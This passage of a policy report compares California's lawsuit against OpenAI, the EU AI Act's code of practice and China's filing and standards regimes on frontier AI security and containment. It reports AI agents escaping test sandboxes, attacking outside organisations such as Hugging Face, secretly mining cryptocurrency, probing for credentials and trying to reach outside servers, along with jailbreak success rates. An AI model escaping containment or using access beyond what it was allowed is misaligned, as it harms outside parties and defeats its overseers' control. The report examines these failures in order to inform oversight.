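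The claim about 80 incidents is harder to assess because Bonta's office describes them in two ways. It says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and it also calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. These may be different things, since an agent that reaches the internet and does nothing there has escaped without attacking anyone. Eighty attacks on outside organisations would be much worse than 80 escapes of mixed severity. The state may not know how many of the incidents were attacks either, because it says that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

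OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. This is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations, and Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

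OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The independent report gives OpenAI less support than it seems to, because its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the compromise, and Bonta is asking about both.

### Why the state used general laws

Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press mentions a claim under SB 53 in its account of the suit. The law's text suggests why. To win such a claim, the state would have to show that OpenAI failed to report a critical incident, broke its own framework, or made a false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework. The first is doubtful because the law defines a critical incident narrowly. The second depends on how loosely OpenAI wrote its framework, and the third has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.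 The only remedy SB 53 gives the attorney general is a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, so winning would not get Bonta what he mainly wants, a court order on how OpenAI tests its models.

State attorneys general are also used to suing under consumer-protection and nuisance laws. Florida used both in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state later asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

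Neither of these general laws includes a technical standard, so a judge would have to decide what a safe test environment looks like while each side's experts disagree. The deception claim also depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta's office says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight during experimental tests. The state would have had less to sue over if OpenAI had promised nothing, so other developers may say less about their containment.

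Bonta may have another basis for demanding changes. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. The agreement would not apply to other developers.

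### What a subpoena produced

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Less than seven weeks later, Bonta accused the company of obstructing his investigation. Johnson quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI had provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

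If this is accurate, OpenAI gave the invited researchers from METR and Redwood, who read the agents' transcripts and interviewed staff, far more information than it gave the chief law officer of its home state. The researchers could not demand anything, but they also could not punish OpenAI, and they had let it limit the questions. A company that expects a lawsuit has reasons to be more careful with a prosecutor, some of them legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and limiting legal liability. It may also need more than a few weeks to search its records. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

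The dispute shows that a right to demand documents is weaker than it looks. The company searches its own systems, decides what fits the request and redacts the result. The regulator doesn't know what else exists, so it struggles to ask for the right things or to prove that something is missing. It can ask a judge to enforce the demand, but this takes time, and the company may change its test environments before the judge rules. An on-site assessor with a duty to give the state unredacted findings would avoid much of this delay. The November proposal for licensed verifiers may therefore do more for containment than the better-known power to shut models down.

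### Federal bills and the FTC

The federal government has not filled the gap. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for independent security audits, according to Reuters, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The White House relies on its voluntary accord with the companies. In December 2025 it ordered federal agencies to block or override state AI rules that it considers burdensome, according to Akin Gump. Congress could replace California's rules with weaker ones, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

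State laws give foreign governments very little information. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its own agencies and the federal government, but does not list foreign authorities as recipients. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will write an annual report with anonymised totals, which will not reveal which company had an incident or how serious it was. Foreign governments may learn more from California's suit if OpenAI has to produce its records and some of them become public.

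## The European Union's code of practice and its AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a right to demand access to a developer's models, which California's SB 53 does not. Article 55 of the Act also directly requires a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*). Systemic risk is, roughly, risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the European market. The law presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies from outside the Union have the same duty if they place a model on its market (scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

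Article 55 does not define "adequate", but a code of practice gives the detail. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, which published it in July 2025. Companies may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that contains the security rules and applies only to models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would bind 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duty focused on frontier models.

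### Attackers and protections

A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders and outside criminals. The chapter defines the outside criminals as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is almost exactly the attacker in RAND's SL3. The code therefore sets a minimum, which neither SB 53 nor the Seoul commitments do. That minimum may be stricter than some signatories' own policies, such as Google DeepMind's goal of SL2 or slightly above for some dangerous models.

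The minimum does not mention hostile states. A signatory must also plan for "other expected threat actors" based on what its models can do, so a company whose model is very capable at hacking would struggle to justify leaving states out. But the company itself judges which actors to expect. If frontier companies are already broadly at SL3, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, they could meet the minimum without improving their security.

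The chapter also lists protections for unreleased weights. Among other things, a signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- raise an alert when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory;
- check at least every six months which people and software have access;
- run background checks on staff and contractors who might get access.

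A good register of model copies would account for any forgotten on a research cluster. A company may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The chapter gives containment much less attention. It treats AI models as possible insiders and lists sandboxes (isolated environments such as virtual machines) among the protections, but the sandboxes' stated purpose is to stop a model from copying out its own weights. OpenAI's agents took no weights in July, and OpenAI could have described the environment they escaped from as a sandbox.

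Other parts of the chapter could support stricter containment. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model and the risk that it enables large cyberattacks. They may not continue to develop or use a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable.

### Who checks the security claims

The chapter requires a company to have outside evaluators test a model's dangerous capabilities, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or the company cannot find anybody qualified. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, about twice as long as METR had for an OpenAI model in November 2025.

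The rule for security is weaker, because a signatory needs regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company decides whether it is. The largest laboratories employ excellent security engineers, so they could reasonably claim an exemption. They still have to arrange frequent red-teaming, in which testers try to break in, but their own staff can do it. A developer could therefore claim to stop SL3 attackers even if no outsider had tested its defences.

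Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with its Security Goal, all its security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they match RAND's scale or other recognised guidance. The public may get only a summary. The Office normally receives the report without redactions, but companies may redact anything that national security laws require them to withhold. The American or Chinese government could use such a law to stop its companies from telling European officials how they protect their model weights from spies, which is probably what those officials most want to know.

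### Reporting an incident within five days

A signatory must report a serious incident within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights and cyberattacks by the model. After the initial report, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

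The Hugging Face attack fits this definition far better than California's. OpenAI learned of its responsibility on 20 July, so the five-day rule would have required a report by 25 July. OpenAI seems to have met that deadline, because CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* quotes a Commission official as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

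Like California's deadline, the European one starts only when the company itself discovers the incident, so it would not have sped up Anthropic's report of its April intrusion. OpenAI's message board in May was probably a "near miss", which does not require a separate incident report. OpenAI might have had to update its model report, but only if the near miss seriously undermined the case for the model's safety, and then only within "a reasonable amount of time".

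### Who has signed

The table follows the September 2026 version of the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It omits four smaller signatories: AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Dweve and Open Hippo.

| Home country | Signed the whole code | Signed in part | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | xAI (Safety and Security chapter only) | Meta |
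| France | LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias | | |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs | | |
| Italy | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb | | |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| China | | | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta openly declined to sign the code. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports only that the three Chinese companies had not signed by early 2026, which may not mean they refused. xAI signed only part of the code, but that part covers everything that matters for security and containment.

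Mistral has signed the code but has no published safety framework. If it has a model with systemic risk, the code requires it to adopt a framework and show it to the AI Office. The Office may therefore know much more about Mistral's security than the experts who gave the company an F in the AI Safety Index.

Companies that haven't signed the code are still bound by the Act, but they may demonstrate compliance through "other appropriate methods", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta, which hasn't signed, has to explain its own measures and persuade the AI Office that they are adequate, without an agreed list to point to. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories more predictability because it will focus on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi reported in *AI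 developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

The code is meant to be temporary. Under Article 55, companies may rely on it until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU recognises as a way of complying with a particular law. Such a standard could help verification a lot if it defined "adequate" through tests that two assessors would perform in the same way. The chapter mostly lists objectives and measures, and it doesn't specify, for example, how long a sandbox should withstand a capable model. Its drafters hoped that it would become a starting point for global standards. For now, a signatory can explain how its defences compare with an international standard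 or with RAND's scale. This helps the AI Office compare companies, but each company chooses which comparison to make.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The table also includes the power to inspect premises, which applies to AI systems but not to the models they are built on.

| Power | What officials may do | Main limit |
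|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Demand documents and other evidence of compliance | The company searches its own records |
| Model evaluation | Test a model themselves or appoint experts | Information already gathered must be insufficient, unless officials are investigating a systemic risk |
| Market measures | Request fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | These affect only the European market |
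| Fines | Charge up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | The company may first answer the preliminary findings |
| On-site inspection | Enter premises, examine records, question staff and seal rooms | Only AI systems, and only premises in the Union |

The fines are large enough to matter. For companies with more than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is 3% of turnover. A company with €20 billion in turnover would risk €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission has also shown that it will fine American companies. In July, it ordered Google to pay €890 million under a different digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

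Article 92 of the Act, which empowers the European Commission to evaluate models, mentions access through a software interface or to source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, adds model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and up to "all levels of access granted to employees". The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can therefore order much deeper access than OpenAI has granted its own assessors.

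The AI Office can also choose the evaluators, which avoids the main problem with Accenture's role at Anthropic. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it might count against METR or Apollo Research, which have signed access agreements with OpenAI and have some of the most relevant experience.

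### Access to a model is not access to a building

An order under Article 92 could let an official in Brussels log into a computer in California, but not enter the building. The only power of entry is in an amendment to the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. That power covers AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, and is limited to premises "located in the Union". Officials investigating such a product could therefore enter an American developer's office in Paris and question the staff, but they could not inspect its research cluster in Texas.

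Remote access is enough for some security checks. An official could read the register of weight copies and test whether an ordinary employee's account can download a model. But the register won't show a copy on a laptop that nobody recorded, and the official can't check remotely who walks past the guards.

For containment, the most important question is which machines the Commission can access. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server that did not host the model, so OpenAI could argue that an evaluation does not cover that server. The Commission could answer that its list of possible forms of access is open-ended and that it needs access to the server to judge the risk. A court might have to settle the dispute, and OpenAI could rebuild its test environment in the meantime.

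If a government outside Europe forbade a company to open its systems, the Commission could fine the company or restrict its model. Either measure might persuade the company to resume talks, but officials would still not know whether the weights were safe.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security against physical, human and AI-related threats, outside evaluations, and the monitoring of released models. The other set covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

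The Commission did not name the recipients, but a headline from the Swiss news site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic. The containment failures clearly influenced the requests. According to etailment, which cites the German outlet Heise, officials were concerned about OpenAI models that used websites and communication channels against the company's rules, and a spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control.

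Little is publicly known about the companies' replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that many of these replies concern training data, so it is unclear whether any Chinese developer had to explain how it protects its weights. A request doesn't imply that the company has broken the law.

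Written answers have the same weakness as the documents OpenAI gave California. The Commission is therefore building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment. These should help officials test what a model can do, but officials will learn much less from them about the developer's own environment, where an overlooked internet connection may be the real problem.

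Staffing is another limit. The drafters of the security chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They complained that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. In July the Commission announced 38 more staff and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The drafters had asked for such a channel, and it may be the AI Office's best chance of learning of a problem in a laboratory it cannot enter.

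### Whether the European market levels practice

The argument for a worldwide effect is that foreign companies will adopt European rules everywhere because they want European customers. This is more plausible for security than for many other rules, because a company can switch off a product feature for users in Germany but can't vary the protection of the same model weights by customer location. Eight American companies signed the whole code. OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed EU officials about tests that had nothing to do with European customers, which is quite strong evidence that the AI Act affects how they behave.

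It is harder to show that the code changed companies' defences. Companies that already planned to encrypt weights and restrict access could sign without doing much more. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the code with companies' existing voluntary commitments and practices. Someone would have to repeat that comparison with evidence from inside the companies to find out whether the code improved security or mostly recorded what they were already doing.

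The claim is weakest for models that never leave the laboratory. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code covers development too, so the AI Office can ask how a company protected a model that it later sold. But most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, so OpenAI could argue that the security duty did not apply to that model. This argument would not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

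The EU also has no leverage over a company that stays out of the European market. A Chinese developer that serves only Chinese customers is subject to Chinese rules, and a state laboratory that sells nothing would have no European revenue to lose. An American company could release its best model at home first and delay the European release until it was ready to meet the EU's rules.

An open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act, according to Arab 48. Under the code, the developer must protect the weights until it publishes them, which makes sense. But none of the code's security commitment, including the sandbox, applies to a model that is less capable than the best one already available for download. This exemption is reasonable for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it is a mistake for containment, because a slightly weaker model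 can still do harm during a test. The exemption will also cover more models as published ones improve.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Reuters on 9 October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. She has a good case on legal powers, because the rules cover a model's development as well as its sale and let the Commission demand access to weights, which few regulators can do. She also said, according to cash.ch, that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That advice would not have prevented the breach in July, since the agents escaped during a test.

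Four days after her interview, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they argued voluntary commitments were not enough and that advanced models should start out isolated from external networks, under independent oversight. The European system has gaps by the letter's standards, though the letter was not aimed at the AI Act in particular. The code does not require network isolation, and it lets a confident company skip outside security reviews.

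The Act solves part of the cross-border problem within Europe, where 27 countries can rely on one office instead of each examining OpenAI separately. But the AI Office must keep companies' reports confidential. The code's drafters urged it to work more closely with other governments while respecting trade secrets, and unless it finds a way to do so, officials in Washington, Beijing or London will learn little about what it finds.

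## China's filing system, standards and company commitments

In practice, developers in China need state approval before offering a chatbot to the public, which neither California nor the European Union requires. Since August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). But the approval is for public products, and most of the risks to model weights and containment arise before a developer has a public product.

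### Filing before release

A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs the full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies entering the Chinese market. A company that builds an application on another company's filed model only has to register it with the local office of the regulator. Companies had registered 955 applications this way by the end of October. Registration normally avoids a full review of how the developer trained the underlying model and on what data, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), so all 955 applications depend on how thorough the review was when the underlying model was filed.

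It is hard to judge from outside how thoroughly the regulator reviews each service. The number of filed services rose by 257 between the end of June and the end of October, or about two a day, but the regulator doesn't publish how long it spends on each. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the totals count neither models nor companies. The totals also don't measure how well anyone guards model weights.

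The rules cover security, data protection and content, including a duty to respect "core socialist values". Officials may inspect a service and make its provider explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. This gives them more power than the outside assessors at OpenAI, who had to negotiate what they could see.

However, the 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China. Sabio says internal research and employee-only tools generally need no filing. A Chinese developer could therefore run a test like OpenAI's in July, on a prototype it never meant to release, without filing anything.

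### The standard behind the filing

The assessment follows a standard from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The committee published its basic security requirements for generative AI in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654, replaced them in November 2025. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings.

The requirements are unusually precise about what a model may say. The 2024 text requires the developer to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about content, such as discrimination or threats to state power. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Assessors must also check samples of the training data. The developer may carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and the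 regulator then reviews the result.

No requirement for containment is as precise. The closest one is to isolate a model's training environment from the environment that serves the public, to prevent leaks and improper access. OpenAI's test environment in July could have met that requirement even though the agents got out to the internet, because they didn't get into ChatGPT. A containment rule would need to limit what the training environment can reach outside the company.

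### The multi-level protection scheme

Among China's schemes, the multi-level protection scheme comes closest to laboratory security, though it is older and has little to do with AI. The Ministry of Public Security runs it, and the Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to follow it. An operator grades each of its information systems from 1 to 5 by how much harm a failure would do to citizens, public order or national security, and registers systems at Level 2 and above with the police. A licensed assessment firm must test a Level 3 system at least once a year, and the police are supposed to inspect it yearly too.

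The main technical standard, GB/T 22239 of 2019, also specifies which attackers a system should withstand at each level. Level 2 systems should withstand small outside groups with few resources, Level 3 systems organised groups with considerable resources, and Level 4 systems state-level attackers. This resembles RAND's scale more closely than anything in American law does. The two shouldn't be treated as equivalent, though, because the Chinese standard gives no budgets or staff numbers for each group, and its controls may not be enough to stop the attackers it describes.

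Some of those controls would help with containment. At Level 3, an operator must be able to detect or restrict unauthorised connections from inside its network to the outside. This requirement is presumably aimed at employees, but the same controls may also work on connections made by an AI agent. The Cybersecurity Law also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, whereas SB 53 has no such rule for test logs.

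The scheme can cover a training cluster because a cluster is an information system. But, as with SOC 2 reports, a result applies only to the systems that were assessed. A Level 3 result for Alibaba's public cloud would not show that anybody had tested the cluster that trains its next model. The 2019 standard has extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile devices, connected objects and industrial control, but none for AI. An assessor may therefore treat model weights like any other large file, although one copy can be worth more than the rest of the system.

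| Check | Subject | Who checks | Training clusters | Model weights | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing with the CAC | A public service, its training data and its content controls | The developer or a contractor, then local and national regulators | Mostly outside the review | No specific check | Outside, until the developer seeks to launch |
| National standard for generative AI | Training data, answers and safeguards | The same | Must be separate from the public service | Only indirectly | Outside, until the developer seeks to launch |
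| Multi-level protection scheme | Networks, access, logs and premises | Licensed assessment firms and the police | Yes, if the operator registers them at Level 2 or above | As ordinary data | As ordinary data |

### From frameworks to binding rules on agents

China's voluntary documents address loss of control more than its binding checks do. TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, which cites the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng, version 1.0 dealt with risks inside models and in their use. Version 2.0, in 2025, also covered wider effects on jobs and ethics and added principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 focuses on agents and robots.

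TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles, and its preface warns that models show signs of improving themselves. It has separate guidelines for research and development, a stage the filing system mostly doesn't cover. It also covers the possibility that an advanced AI will acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

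An appendix on agents has more practical advice, according to OhmyNews. It says that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human should approve risky operations. It also says that a company retiring an agent should cancel its credentials and clean up any processes still running. OpenAI's agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, so giving each agent its own identity would have been a clear improvement there.

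The framework doesn't bind anyone by itself, but OhmyNews describes a chain in which it shapes national standards, then rules for each industry and finally company practice. Some of its content is already being turned into requirements. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says that a policy issued in May by the CAC and two other government bodies names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

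The framework's idea of safety is broader than the American one. It covers illegal information, cognitive warfare and damage to cultural diversity, and it lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent to AI. Two governments could therefore agree to inspections for "AI safety" but send inspectors to look for different things.

### What Chinese companies have promised

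Chinese companies also have a domestic counterpart to the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close links to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect their data and infrastructure. The alliance published an updated version in July 2025.

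The Chinese commitments cover more developers in China than the Seoul commitments do, and the infrastructure work they promise should include training clusters. But they share the main faults of the Seoul commitments, because a signatory doesn't have to say what kind of attacker it can withstand or let an outsider test its defences.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, went further in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets yellow lines, which act as early warnings, and red lines, which a developer should not cross. A model below the yellow line can be used routinely. A model past the yellow line needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and if it passes the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. Anthropic and its American competitors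 have since weakened their commitments to this kind of pause.

The laboratory also tested models against these lines, and its first report found that none had crossed a red line. An update in February 2026 covered dangers such as self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. These tests measure only what models can do, and no large Chinese company is known to have adopted the lines as a binding rule for its own training.

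### What is public about DeepSeek and Alibaba

The best-known security lapse at a Chinese developer happened at DeepSeek. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz reported the exposure.

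The lapse is evidence that DeepSeek had poor security habits at the time, but it did not show that a thief could reach unreleased weights, because the database belonged to the service DeepSeek runs for users. A protection scheme assessment of the database should have caught the missing password, so either nobody had assessed it or the assessment missed something basic. Nearly two years later, DeepSeek publishes too little for outsiders to tell how much, if at all, its practices have improved.

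The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order is informative about American policy but adds no evidence about DeepSeek's laboratory.

The most informative Chinese account of a containment failure appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba paper on training an agent called ROME. The paper reports that Alibaba's cloud firewall raised alarms about traffic from the company's training servers. The research team first suspected an ordinary misconfiguration or break-in. It then matched the times of the alarms against training records and found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either.

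The episode is much like the one at OpenAI, and the team deserves credit for publishing it. But the team reported it in a research paper, and nobody independent investigated, so outsiders can't tell whether other Alibaba teams had the same problem or whether the fixes worked.

Alibaba otherwise publishes little that would help an outsider verify its practices. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which scores company disclosure item by item, gives it zero on disclosing how it acquires training data. When Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it had not yet published a technical report or model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A good technical report can reveal incidents like ROME's, though neither document would normally describe a company's defences.

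### Cohere's claim about a Qwen model

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere claimed that one of Alibaba's downloadable models had tried to contact a server in Beijing from inside a closed sandbox. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model made the attempt just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Cohere asked the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, looked for transfer tools and tried to upload a test string to a storage area on Alibaba's cloud. The sandbox had no outside network connection, so nothing left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

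Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, so most evaluations would miss it. On a service handling ten million calls a week, it could occur up to a hundred times a week.

Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own network command and collecting hundreds of completions. In 23 to 36 per cent of them, the model tried an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere reads this as an attempt to get credentials. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4 to 92 per cent, and more of them pointed to servers on Cohere's watchlist.

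Critics objected that these experiments steered the model. A model that has seen thousands of network commands will finish one that somebody else starts, and it has to fill in some address. This is a good objection to the percentages, which don't measure how often the model would behave this way unprompted. But it doesn't explain the first attempt, which Cohere says happened without any steering.

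The innocent explanation is that Alibaba trained the model on many practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, and the model learned to do the same. Cohere says this is possible but can't rule out a deliberate "call home" mechanism. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) reports that researchers who reviewed the evidence thought messy training was the more likely cause. Cohere then released its raw records. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who read them was convinced that Qwen invents suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor or of intentional concealment.

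Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, and no later explanation from the company is widely known. Cohere competes with Qwen and sells itself to governments as a "sovereign" supplier, so it gains if they distrust Chinese models. This conflict of interest is less serious because Cohere released the records, which lets others check the model's behaviour. But Cohere says that only the laboratory that trained the model could know the cause.

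### What a downloaded model can and cannot reveal

Foreign testers can run open-weight models on their own machines for as long as they like, without asking the developer, and publish what they find. No American company lets a foreign government do this with its best closed model.

Tests of this kind have produced useful results. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that one DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for American models. TechRepublic's *Benchmarks Find ‘DeepSeek-V3-0324 Is More Vulnerable Than Qwen2.5-Max’* reports that, in a test by the company Protect AI, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input worked 77 per cent of the time on DeepSeek's model and 47 per cent on Alibaba's. These models are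 now old, so the numbers should not be applied to current ones.

Reports of such tests often call one model "more secure" than another, meaning that it is harder to manipulate. This has no bearing on whether the developer protects the model's weights. A laboratory that protects its weights poorly can still release a model that refuses criminal requests.

The same caution applies to containment. The Standard reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Since the model can escape at least one professionally built environment, Moonshot needs strong containment when it trains similar models. But the sandbox was the institute's, so the incident isn't evidence that Moonshot's own containment is weak.

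Even a long examination of the weights has limits. Willison, writing about an earlier Qwen model, argued that nobody can conclusively exclude a backdoor while the training data stay closed. The released weights also contain no record of who could copy them before release, which servers the training environment could reach, or what an earlier version did during training. If Qwen learned its habit from practice tasks on Alibaba's cloud, the habit is a clue about those tasks, but the model could have learned the addresses from text without ever having a working connection. The ROME incident became public because Alibaba's researchers wrote about it, and foreign testers could not have reconstructed it from the released model.

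### State supervision and its confidential results

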